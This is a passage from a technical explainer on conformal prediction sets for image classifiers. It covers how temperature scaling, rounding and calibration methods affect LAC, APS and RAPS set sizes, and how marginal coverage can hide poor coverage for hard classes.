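LAC sets stay the same, as noted earlier, when one increasing function changes every softmax probability. The reason applies to any nonconformity score. Apply a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score, and the $k$-th smallest becomes $g(\hat q)$, where $\hat q$ was the old threshold. A label then enters the set under exactly the same condition as before:

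$$g\bigl(s(x,y)\bigr) \le g(\hat q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s(x,y) \le \hat q$$

For instance, raising every softmax probability in the 1,000-image example to the 35th power turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.70, so the network looks less confident. (The new values don't sum to 1, but LAC doesn't require that.) The cut-off also becomes 0.70, so every image gets the same set as before, including the 47 images with wrong singletons. For changes to the probabilities, this argument holds only for LAC, whose score depends on one probability. APS adds several probabilities, so changing each of them can change the order of the sums.

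*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that scores don't have to be numbers, as long as they can be put in order. For example, a label's score could be a pair of values, with the first giving its distance from the predicted label in a hierarchy of categories and the second an ordinary classification score to break ties. Conformal prediction then works as usual, and its sets favor labels from neighbouring parts of the hierarchy.

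The function has to be the same for every image. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) uses a different increasing function for each input, replacing a score with its estimated percentile among the scores that true labels would get for that input. A score of 0.3 might be at the 95th percentile for an easy image and at the 40th for a hard one. Within a single image, the labels stay in the same order, so its possible sets are the same as before. But the order of scores across images changes, which changes how far down the ranking each image's set extends.

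### Why temperature can't change LAC sets with two labels

Temperature scaling also keeps the order of the labels for each image. Whether it changes the LAC sets therefore depends on what it does to the order between images. With two labels, the softmax probability of label $y$ depends only on its lead over the other label, $\Delta_y = z_y - z_{\text{other}}$:

$$\hat\pi_y(T) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{e^{z_y/T} + e^{z_{\text{other}}/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta_y/T}}$$

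At any temperature, a larger $\Delta_y$ means a larger probability and a lower LAC score. The order of all the scores, across images and labels, is therefore just the reverse order of the leads, and the leads don't depend on $T$. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the same result. One can also write the new probability as a function of the old one, $p$:

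$$p \;\longmapsto\; \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

This is a single increasing function for all images, so the sets can't change. For example, at $T = 2$, a cut-off of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and a label with a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.75 and stays out of the set.

With three or more labels, a probability depends on several leads at once:

$$\hat\pi_y(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)/T}}$$

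Changing $T$ changes how much each lead counts in the sum, so two images can swap places, as in the earlier example with confidences of 0.50 and 0.48. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives another example, with confidences of 0.576 for the first image and 0.512 for the second. At $T = 3$ these become 0.411 and 0.428. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 for the first image and 3, 2.9 and 0 for the second produce these numbers. The first image's top label has a moderate lead over both other labels, while the second's is almost tied with one and far ahead of the other. As the temperature rises from low to high, the deciding factor shifts from the lead over the runner-up to the lead over the average logit.

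This changes which sets LAC can produce. At $T = 1$, a cut-off of 0.55 gives the first image a singleton and the second an empty set. At $T = 3$, a cut-off of 0.42 gives the first image an empty set and the second a singleton, which no cut-off could do at $T = 1$. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) uses a similar example to explain why temperature scaling can help when sets are built from a probability cut-off. In its experiments, the calibrated network produced smaller sets.

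It is less clear how often images swap places in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that temperature can reorder only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose confidences are equal at some particular temperature. This is probably an underestimate, because although exact equality is rare at any one temperature, every pair of images whose confidences cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one changes order. Still, the effect on LAC sets seems to be small. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling raised the average set size from 2.23 to 2.34 labels for one network and lowered it from 1.88 to 1.83 for another.

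### The same overconfidence with and without the order

If only the order matters, then overconfidence harms LAC sets only when the network loses the order between inputs. In a changed version of the 1,000-image example, the 950 correctly classified images keep their confidence, but all 50 errors have a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99. Average confidence falls by at most 0.0025, so the network is almost as overconfident as before. With a 90% target, the cut-off is still 0.99 because it comes from a correctly classified image. No error reaches that cut-off, so all 50 get empty sets, and every singleton contains the true label.

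| | Errors mostly above 0.99 | Errors all below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct singletons | 901 | 901 |
| Wrong singletons | 47 | 0 |
| Empty sets | 52 | 99 |
| Average set size | 0.948 | 0.901 |

When the target is below the accuracy, the average size therefore indicates how well the network's confidence separates errors from correct predictions. If the separation is perfect, the average equals the target. If errors are as confident as correct predictions, LAC removes the same share of each, and the average is the target divided by the accuracy. For Dabah and Tirer's ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, these two values are 0.90 and 0.95, and the measured average of 0.91 is close to perfect separation. The study's two CIFAR-10 networks were badly overconfident and needed the highest temperatures of its six networks, 1.76 and 1.80, to correct their confidence. Even so, their errors were mostly less confident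 than their correct predictions.

When the target coverage is above the network's accuracy, long sets also come from poor ranking among low-probability labels. To cover a misclassified image whose true label has a probability of 0.0005, LAC must include every label with a probability of at least 0.0005 on every other image. The length of the sets then depends on how many wrong labels reach that threshold. If wrong labels almost never reached it, most sets would still be short.

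Applying an increasing function cannot restore an order that has been lost. If an error and a correct prediction have identical logits, telling them apart requires other information, such as the network's internal features.

### When rounding destroys the order

Rounding can erase differences between predictions that are present in the logits. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the top softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17. Leads of 17 and 30 therefore give the same confidence, although the second prediction may be much more reliable. With 16-bit numbers, a lead of about 8 is enough.

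Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and confidence became worse at picking out errors. They then found that the standard 32 bits were not always enough either. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| Precision | Images with a rounding error | AUROC of confidence |
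|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.16% | 0.693 |
| 32-bit | 81.79% | 0.859 |
| 64-bit | 1.88% | 0.949 |

The network and its 98.76% accuracy were the same throughout. A less confident convolutional network had rounding errors on only 1.47% of the images at 32 bits, and these errors barely changed its AUROC. The most accurate and confident networks are therefore the most vulnerable to rounding errors.

LAC gives a correct prediction a score of exactly 0 when its confidence is exactly 1. The transformer misclassified 1.24% of the images, so at 16 bits it classified at least 90.9% of all images correctly with a confidence that rounded to 1. The threshold would therefore be 0 for any coverage target of 90% or lower. A user who asked for 80% coverage would get the same sets as one who asked for 90%, and coverage would be about 91% or 92% for both.

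Laplante mentions a standard remedy for ties, adding a little random noise to the scores. This restores coverage to the target but can't recover the order of the tied images, so chance would decide which of them get an empty set. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

Very small probabilities also cause trouble. The 32-bit floating-point format can store probabilities as small as $10^{-38}$, but LAC subtracts the probability from 1, and the result rounds to 1 if the probability is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. In the 1,000-image example with a 98% target, suppose the true label's probability was below this value for 20 of the misclassified images. The threshold would then be exactly 1, and no label could score above it, so every set would contain all 1,000 labels.

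For LAC, there is a simple way to avoid both problems. Because only the order matters, one can replace the probability $p$ by its log-odds, which is an increasing function of $p$ and can be calculated directly from the logits:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_y - \ln \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}$$

The negative of this value works as the nonconformity score. This score gives the same sets as LAC in exact arithmetic, and it keeps a lead of 17 distinct from a lead of 30.

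APS has no such shortcut, because it adds up probabilities. Xi and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with a ResNet18 at temperatures from 0.12 to 0.2. Moderately low temperatures had made the sets smaller, but in this range the sets grew as the temperature fell, and coverage rose above the 90% target. At a temperature of 0.12, a 2-logit lead becomes 16.7, so even an unremarkable prediction gets a probability near 1.

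Xi and colleagues explain that the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero. The running total then stops growing partway down the ranking, so all the labels after that point have the same score. In exact arithmetic, the total would keep growing until it passed the threshold, which would end the set. With rounding, the threshold can be at or above the final total, and the set then includes every label. In their illustration, a set that should have held four labels held all of them. The random term in APS doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies the label's own probability, which is zero. Such a set always contains the true label, so coverage rises along with the average size.

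Dabah and Tirer had the same problem with a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100. At very low temperatures the threshold approached 1 and the sets became far too large, presumably because of numerical errors, so they kept their main experiments at temperatures of 0.3 and above. Dividing logits by 0.12 multiplies them by about 8, so a network whose training had inflated its logits that much would give the same oversized sets at a temperature of 1. The problem could therefore arise even though few people would choose a temperature of 0.12.

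## What temperature scaling does to prediction sets

Rounding becomes a problem only at very low temperatures. People normally use the temperature that corrects the network's confidence, and for an overconfident network that temperature is above 1. Many researchers routinely apply this scaling before conformal prediction. According to Xi and colleagues, the reasoning is that good confidence calibration should give precise probabilities, and precise probabilities should give reliable prediction sets. Dabah and Tirer found four earlier papers, including the one that introduced RAPS, that scaled the temperature first without measuring the effect on the sets.

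The expectation has some theoretical support. If the softmax probabilities are the true ones, LAC gives the smallest sets on average, and the randomized version of APS gives every image the target coverage. But temperature scaling fits a single number, which can't make all 1,000 probabilities true for every image. The result for APS also concerns coverage rather than set size, so better probabilities could make its coverage more even across images but its sets larger. Researchers found roughly this when they tested it.

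### Longer sets with more even coverage

Dabah and Tirer tested six networks, all overconfident, with a 90% coverage target. For each network, they used 10% of the labelled validation images to fit the temperature, another 10% to compute the conformal threshold, and the rest to measure the sets. They repeated this with 100 random splits. Each arrow in the table points from the result without temperature scaling to the result with it.

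| Dataset and network | Temperature | LAC size | APS size | RAPS size | APS coverage gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.227 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.024 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.524 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.469 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
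| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.761 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.802 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

LAC sets hardly changed, which is expected if temperature scaling rarely changes the order of the scores. APS and RAPS sets grew for every network. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the average APS set grew by 72%, while overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90%.

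Temperature scaling spread coverage more evenly across classes for APS and RAPS. The coverage gap in the last column measures how far a class's coverage deviates from 90%, averaged over the 5% of classes with the largest deviations (five classes on CIFAR-100). Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than ten points, so larger gaps must come from classes whose true label is too often missing from the prediction set. The gap narrowed on all six networks for both methods. For LAC, it widened on four and narrowed on two, never by more than a point.

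A few very large sets could have caused the rise in the averages, so Dabah and Tirer also compared the sets image by image. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the set grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same size for about half, and shrank for a small minority. The reductions were also much smaller than the increases.

The table's row for DenseNet121 on ImageNet is odd. The model's temperature was only 1.024, which barely changes any probability, yet its APS sets grew by 18%. The 4% growth in its RAPS sets is easier to believe. The general pattern doesn't depend on this row.

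Part of each coverage gap is due to chance. Setting aside the two 10% samples left about 80 test images per label on CIFAR-100 and 40 on ImageNet. Even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, coverage measured on so few images would vary, and the worst 5% of classes would miss the target by roughly 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 on ImageNet. The scaled ResNet50's gap of 9.0 points is therefore close to what chance alone would produce, which makes the improvement from 12.6 more impressive than it looks. LAC's gaps on ImageNet, between 23 and 25 points, are far too large for chance to explain.

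On these figures, RAPS with temperature scaling looks like a good choice if you want even coverage and reasonably short sets. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, it averaged 4.96 labels with a gap of 7.9 points, better on both measures than APS with or without temperature scaling. For the ResNet152 on ImageNet, it averaged 4.30 labels with a gap of 15.2 points, better on both measures than unscaled APS. But for the DenseNet121 on ImageNet, its gap of 17.6 points was wider than that of APS.

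### Six ways to calibrate confidence

Temperature scaling might have been an unlucky choice of method. Xi and colleagues therefore tried six methods of confidence calibration on a ResNet50 for CIFAR-100. Two of them change the training: label smoothing, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The other four work on a trained network. Besides temperature scaling and Platt scaling, they were vector scaling, which rescales each label's logit separately, and a Bayesian method that takes account of uncertainty about the network's weights. With a 90% target, the results were as follows:

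| Method | ECE (%) | APS size | RAPS size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.79 | 4.91 | 2.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62 | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06 | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| Bayesian method | 4.30 | 7.55 | 6.46 |
| Platt scaling | 3.81 | 7.75 | 3.72 |
| Label smoothing | 4.39 | 11.9 | 9.50 |
| Mixup | 2.96 | 12.5 | 10.2 |

Every method lowered the ECE and made the prediction sets larger. This also happened with a 95% target, so the result was the same in all 24 comparisons. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 3.69% to 2.24% and raised the average APS set size from 9.06 labels to 12.1.

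Xi and colleagues conclude that better calibration comes with larger sets. That holds when each method is compared with the untreated network, but not when the methods are compared with each other. Label smoothing had the highest ECE of the six and the second-longest sets, while temperature scaling had the second-lowest ECE and the shortest sets. Each method's effect on the low-ranked labels explains set size better. Label smoothing trains the network to give every wrong label a little probability. The ECE doesn't measure these small amounts, but APS has to add them all up before it reaches its threshold.

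Fillioux and colleagues report that confidence calibration also made prediction sets larger in tests of bigger pretrained models, including CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without labels. However, calibration usually narrowed the coverage gap.

These results may not apply to underconfident networks, because the two experiments above used overconfident ones, and calibrating those meant softening their probabilities. An underconfident network, like the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested, needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities and should normally shorten APS sets. Xi and colleagues have evidence that the size of APS sets depends more on whether the probabilities are softened or sharpened than on whether calibration improves. When they lowered the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 for several networks on ImageNet, APS sets kept getting shorter, even though a temperature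 of 0.5 makes an overconfident network more overconfident. For VGG16, an older convolutional network, the average fell from 20 labels to 5.

### Why softer probabilities lengthen typical sets

Softening lowers every running total that APS uses, and Dabah and Tirer prove that this holds for any image and any number of labels. Sort an image's logits from largest to smallest. Let $A$ be the sum of $e^{z_i}$ over the top $L$ labels and $B$ the sum over the rest, and let $A_T$ and $B_T$ be the same sums with every logit divided by a temperature $T$ above 1. If label $i$ is in the top group and label $j$ is below it, then $z_i \ge z_j$, and so

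$$e^{(z_i - z_j)(1 - 1/T)} \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e^{z_i}\, e^{z_j/T} \;\ge\; e^{z_i/T}\, e^{z_j}$$

Summing over all such pairs gives $A\,B_T \ge A_T\,B$, so $A/B \ge A_T/B_T$. The running total after $L$ labels is $A/(A+B)$, which falls whenever $A/B$ falls. It stays the same only when it includes every label, so that it is always 1, or when all the image's logits are equal.

Every calibration image's APS score is one of these running totals, so every score falls, and the threshold falls with them. RAPS scores and their threshold also fall, because temperature doesn't affect the RAPS penalty for low ranks. The same result holds for the randomized versions. A randomized score lies a fixed fraction $u$ of the way from the running total just before the label to the total just after it, so it falls when both totals fall.

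A lower threshold changes set sizes only if the running totals of new images fall by a different amount. If someone subtracted 0.1 from every score, for example, the threshold would also fall by 0.1 and the sets would stay the same.

A small example with four labels shows how this happens. Suppose a hard calibration image sets the threshold. Its probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its true label ranks third, so the threshold is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. A new image is much clearer, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, so its top label alone reaches the threshold.

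At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of the hard image become 0.325, 0.282, 0.230 and 0.163. Its first three now sum to 0.837, which is the new threshold. The probabilities of the clear image become 0.673, 0.157, 0.099 and 0.070. The first two sum to 0.830, just short of the threshold, so the set needs a third label. (This counts the labels needed to reach the threshold, as Dabah and Tirer do in their analysis. If the set keeps only labels that score at or below the threshold, the clear image goes from no labels to two.)

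| Temperature | Threshold | Clear image, running totals | Labels for the clear image | Labels for the hard image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.996, 0.999, 1.000, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.920, 0.970, 0.990, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.673, 0.830, 0.930, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The threshold fell by only 0.063 because the hard image's probabilities were already fairly even, so softening changed them little. The probability of the clear image's top label fell by 0.247. A set gets longer if the running total at its end falls by more than the threshold's fall plus the margin by which the total previously exceeded the threshold. Here that margin was 0.02, and 0.247 is well above 0.063 + 0.02 = 0.083, so the clear image's set got longer.

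The same condition explains why about half the images in the CIFAR-100 experiment kept their set size. An even clearer image might have 0.9997 on the top label and 0.0001 on each of the others. At a temperature of 2 its confidence is still 0.97, so one label is enough. The images that gain labels are mostly those in between, which are clear enough to start with a short set but lose too much confidence at the higher temperature to keep it.

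Some sets shrink, but only when the image's probabilities are at least as evenly spread as those of the image that sets the threshold, and the image is also close to the boundary. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.300, 0.300, 0.299 and 0.101 needs four labels at a temperature of 1, because the first three sum to 0.899, which is below the threshold. At a temperature of 2, the first three sum to 0.838, just above the new threshold, so three labels are enough.

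### How much the theorems prove

A theorem shows that the threshold falls, and it requires hardly any assumptions. Proving that the sets get longer is harder, because the proof has to compare images that the theorem treats separately. Mattei and Loureiro remark that there is surprisingly little theory about temperature scaling given how widely people use it, and they list Dabah and Tirer's work among the exceptions.

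In the 2024 version of their paper, Dabah and Tirer assume that one hard calibration image sets the threshold both before and after scaling. They then ask what happens if a little probability moves to that image's top label, with equal amounts coming from all the others. This is their model of a step from a hard image towards a typical one. The theorem gives a condition under which the step makes the running total after $L$ labels fall further when the probabilities are softened. With $C$ labels, probabilities $\pi_1 \ge \dots \ge \pi_C$ and average probability $\bar\pi = 1/C$, the condition is

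$$T \;>\; \frac{C\sqrt{L}}{(C-L)\,\pi_1} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{L}}{C-L}\,\Bigl\lVert \bigl(\pi_1^{-1}-\bar\pi^{-1},\, \dots,\, \pi_C^{-1}-\bar\pi^{-1}\bigr) \Bigr\rVert_2$$

The theorem holds only for a sufficiently small step, and the clear image above is far from the hard one. It also requires high temperatures. For the hard image in the example and $L = 1$, the condition is $T > 5.4$. With 100 labels, no set of probabilities meets the condition at a temperature below about 7, whereas the temperatures that corrected the two CIFAR-100 networks were about 1.5. The printed condition therefore doesn't support Dabah and Tirer's statement that even a rather small temperature above 1 suffices when the image is hard. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the effect can occur at lower temperatures, as it does in the example at a temperature of 2. For ordinary temperatures, the evidence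 that sets get longer is therefore mainly the experiments, along with the intuition that hard images set the threshold.

Xi and colleagues approach the same question from the other side, by lowering the temperature from some starting value $T_0$. They first prove that APS scores then rise, which is the same result as before in reverse. Under two continuity assumptions about the distribution of the scores, they derive a limit on the average set size with $K$ labels:

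$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| \;\le\; K - \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_1\,\bigl[2\,\epsilon(k,T)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon(k,T)$ is the rise in label $k$'s score, and $c_1$ and $\gamma$ are constants between 0 and 1. As the temperature falls, $\epsilon$ grows and the upper limit on the average set size falls. The paper summarises this as a proof that higher confidence gives smaller sets on average. But the inequality limits only how large the average can be, so an average of 5 labels could rise to 8 while its upper limit fell from 900 to 800.

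### The trend turns at high temperatures

Lower temperatures do not always give smaller sets. In 2024, Dabah and Tirer had tested temperatures from 0.3 to 2, and the APS and RAPS sets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet grew with the temperature. The version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers more. In the slides for *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2025) describe how, as the temperature increases, set size rises to a peak and then declines for both scores on all the datasets, while the coverage gap narrows to a minimum and then widens. According to Dabah and Tirer, the theory in the published version explains this entire trend.

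The case of an extremely high temperature shows why the sets must eventually shrink. All $K$ probabilities are then close to $1/K$, so the running total after $L$ labels is close to $L/K$. The APS score is therefore close to the label's rank divided by $K$, which gives every image practically the same number of labels.

That number is at most about five for the ResNet152 on ImageNet, because its top five labels contain the true one often enough to meet a 90% target. At the temperature that corrects the network's confidence, the average APS set has 11.1 labels, so at some higher temperature the average must fall by more than half. The same argument applies to the other ImageNet network and both CIFAR-100 networks. Their top five labels also contain the true one more than 90% of the time, and their APS sets average between 6.5 and 11.3 labels after temperature scaling.

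The coverage gap has to widen again for the same reason. If every image gets five labels, coverage is near 100% for classes that are easy for the network and below the target for classes whose images often have their true label ranked sixth or lower.

Lowering the temperature always reduces the upper limit in the theorem of Xi and colleagues, but it makes the average set larger when the temperature falls from a very high value towards the peak of the curve. Their advice to lower the temperature works because networks normally start on the rising side of the curve, where lowering it makes the average set smaller.

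### Tuning the temperature for short sets

Xi and colleagues treat short sets as the goal. The temperature that corrects confidence makes the sets longer, so they choose the temperature another way. Their method, Conformal Temperature Scaling (ConfTS), replaces the cross-entropy loss with one based on conformal scores.

The idea starts from the best set one could hope for. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, this is the shortest set that follows the network's ranking and still contains $y$. Conformal prediction would return exactly this set if the threshold were equal to the true label's score. A threshold above it lets in unnecessary labels, and one below it leaves the true label out. ConfTS therefore chooses the temperature that brings the threshold $\hat q(T)$ and the true labels' scores $s_T(x_i, y_i)$ as close together as possible on $m$ labelled images:

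$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(\hat q(T) - s_T(x_i, y_i)\bigr)^2$$

The user computes the threshold in this formula on one part of the held-out images and the scores on another. After fixing the temperature, the user computes the final threshold on fresh calibration images, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Xi and colleagues tested ConfTS on six ImageNet networks with a 90% coverage target, and the average APS set size across the networks fell from 11.0 labels to 5.0. For the ResNet50, ConfTS chose a temperature of 0.705 and reduced the average from 9.06 labels to 4.79. The largest reduction was for a Vision Transformer, from 14.64 labels to 2.32 at a temperature of 0.517. RAPS with a very weak penalty also produced shorter sets, for example 3.56 labels instead of 5.99 for the ResNet50. Coverage stayed at 90% throughout. Comparisons of published set sizes therefore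 need to account for the temperature as well as the score and the random term.

The choice of loss made a large difference. Xi and colleagues first chose the temperature with an earlier loss from Conformal Training, a method that penalises large sets while the network is learning. This reduced the ResNet50's APS average only to 8.86 labels. When they used their own ConfTS loss with the random APS scores instead of the plain ones, the average rose to 12.92. They argue that the random term makes the distance between threshold and score a poor estimate of how many labels are unnecessary. The ConfTS loss can also fit other corrections, such as Platt scaling, with which it reduced the ResNet50's average to 2.57.

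The loss is lowest at a temperature of zero, where rounding makes the sets useless, but the results don't reveal this problem. As the temperature approaches zero, the top label's probability approaches 1. Every plain APS score includes that probability, so the scores and the threshold also approach 1, and the loss approaches zero. With a 90% target, the reported temperatures lie between 0.52 and 0.79, so they must be either local minima or the values at which the optimiser stopped. Anyone using ConfTS should probably check the chosen temperature against a plain search over a range of values. Xi and colleagues mention such a search but reject it because it needs a range fixed in advance and can't handle corrections with many parameters.

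At a low temperature, an APS set holds every label whose logit is within a fixed distance of the top label's logit, provided the network's accuracy is below the target coverage and there are no rounding errors. This is because the probability left over after the first few labels comes almost entirely from the next label in the ranking, and it depends on how far that label's logit is behind the top one. Comparing the leftover probability with a threshold is therefore equivalent to comparing that distance with a cut-off.

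This rule is sensible and explains why the sets are short. But it applies a single cut-off to every image, a feature of LAC that Romano and colleagues designed APS to avoid. If the network is wrong and its top logit has a large lead, the set contains only the wrong label. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their method only makes sets smaller and may not help with conditional coverage.

LAC may be a better starting point than APS for someone who cares only about set size. In Dabah and Tirer's experiments, LAC had the smallest sets for all six networks without any tuning. For the ImageNet ResNet152, its sets averaged 1.95 labels, against 6.34 for APS. The main reason to accept larger sets from APS is that its coverage is more even, and lowering the temperature makes it less so.

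### Separate temperatures for confidence and for sets

Dabah and Tirer agree that longer lists of labels are less useful, but they regard set size as one side of a trade. Their practical advice is to stop using one temperature for two jobs. The network's logits go down two separate branches:

1. On one branch, divide the logits by $T^*$, the temperature that corrects confidence, and report the resulting confidence to the user.
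2. On the other, divide the original logits by a second temperature $\hat T$, and use those probabilities for the scores, the threshold and the sets.

The user picks $\hat T$ according to what the prediction sets are for. Dabah and Tirer recommend a value near zero for small sets, and moving towards a temperature they call $T_c$, in the region where the curves turn, for even coverage. Their accompanying code, *TS4CP* (Dabah and Tirer, 2025), has a setting between 0 and 1 that balances these two goals. At 0 the code searches for the smallest average set, and at 1 for the smallest coverage gap.

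This choice depends on how set size and coverage gap vary with temperature for the given network. Dabah and Tirer suggest estimating both curves on labelled images that aren't used to compute the final threshold, such as those already used to fit $T^*$. The choice of $\hat T$ then can't affect the coverage guarantee. They report that a single split, with about as many images for the curves as for the threshold, gives a good approximation.

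The size curve is easy to estimate because every image contributes to the average. The coverage gap is harder to estimate because each label has few images. If 5,000 ImageNet images are available for the curves, each label has about five, and measured coverage for a label with five images can change only in steps of 20 points. The estimated gap will be far too large at every temperature, so only the shape of the curve can guide the choice of temperature. That may be enough, because chance probably inflates the gap by similar amounts at neighbouring temperatures.

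Dabah and Tirer also propose a shortcut for users who want to adjust the temperature while the system is running. Because the threshold falls smoothly as the temperature rises, users can compute it at a few temperatures and fit a polynomial to estimate it at others. RAPS performed about as well with the fitted thresholds. However, the proof of coverage requires a threshold taken from the ranked calibration scores, so 90% coverage with a fitted threshold depends on how accurate the fit is.

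Users may find it hard to reconcile a prediction set with a confidence computed at a different temperature. Suppose a system reports confidence at a temperature of 2 and builds its sets at a temperature of 1. For the clear image in the example, the user would see a single label with a confidence of 0.67. Both outputs can be correct, because the confidence estimates how often the top label is right, while the singleton only means that this label's score was enough to reach a threshold. But a user who expects a singleton to mean near certainty will be puzzled or, worse, will ignore the 0.67.

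The choice of $\hat T$ also affects whether set size distinguishes clear images from hard ones. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the clear image gets one label and the hard image gets three. At a temperature of 2, both get three, so a reader can no longer use set size to find the hard image. But if the network has misclassified the clear image and the true label ranks second or third, the three-label set contains the true label and the one-label set doesn't. Raising the temperature therefore gives some confidently misclassified images longer sets that include the true label. Because overall coverage stays at 90%, about as many other images must lose the true label from their sets.

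The better temperature therefore depends on how the set is used. Someone who looks through every label, like the doctor choosing the next test, will usually want few labels and can accept a low temperature if no class matters more than the others. If some classes are both difficult and dangerous to miss, the extra labels from a higher temperature may be worth reading. Xi and colleagues measure success by average set size at fixed coverage, which suits only the first case.

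Both of these approaches use a single temperature for all images. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, give each image its own temperature. They also reverse the usual order of the two methods. They run conformal prediction first, then tune the temperature for each image so that its cumulative probabilities satisfy the conformal coverage constraint. Their aim is to use conformal prediction to improve the probabilities.

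## Where coverage fails although the average holds

Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all images. Suppose 80% of the images are easy, and their prediction sets contain the true label 97% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and their sets contain the true label only 62% of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though 38% of the hard images get sets that omit the true label.

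Conditional coverage is coverage within one part of the data, such as a class (all photographs of foxes), a group (all scans from one hospital) or, at the extreme, a single image. Marginal coverage ensures good coverage within a part only if the part is large. With 90% marginal coverage, the sets for up to 10% of all images can miss the true label, and all of these images could belong to the same part. Coverage could then be as low as 50% in a part that makes up a fifth of the images, and zero in a part that makes up a tenth. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate.

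### How overconfidence produces the pattern

In a hypothetical example, LAC has a 90% target and 1,000 calibration images, 800 easy and 200 hard. The threshold is again the 901st smallest score, which here corresponds to a probability cut-off of 0.10. The true label reaches 0.10 on 776 of the easy images and 125 of the hard ones, 901 in all. On the other 75 hard images, the network gives nearly all the probability to wrong labels, leaving less than 0.10 for the true label. Prediction sets for similar new images will omit the true label.

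To cover 90% of the hard images, LAC would need the 181st smallest of their 200 scores as its threshold, where the true label's probability might be 0.001. But four fifths of the calibration scores come from easy images, and almost all of those are low, so LAC reaches its overall target at a much higher probability cut-off.

Now suppose another network makes the same errors less confidently. The true label reaches 0.20 on 151 of the hard images and 750 of the easy ones, again 901 in total, so the cut-off is 0.20. Coverage is now 94% on the easy images and 76% on the hard ones. The gap has shrunk from about 35 points to 18, while marginal coverage is unchanged.

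APS has a similar weakness. If the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to a wrong label, the plain APS score of the true label is above 0.98, so a threshold of 0.96 excludes the true label.

Using a single threshold for inputs of very different difficulty tends to make coverage uneven even when the classifier isn't overconfident. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) shows that, for numerical predictions, a band of constant width with 90% coverage overall covers nearly 100% of outcomes where the noise is small and far fewer than 90% where it is large.

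### The worst-covered classes

Coverage is easiest to check by class, because every labelled test image belongs to one. Fillioux and colleagues set a 90% coverage target, measured the coverage of each ImageNet class and recorded the lowest. The table shows their results for four sizes of DINOv2, a later version of DINO, without temperature scaling. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy.

| Network | F1 score | Average LAC set | Worst class, LAC | Worst class, APS |
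|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (smallest) | 0.795 | 1.87 | 37.0% | 52.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.839 | 1.36 | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| DINOv2-L | 0.862 | 1.21 | 32.6% | 50.2% |
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 0.867 | 1.18 | 24.4% | 45.8% |

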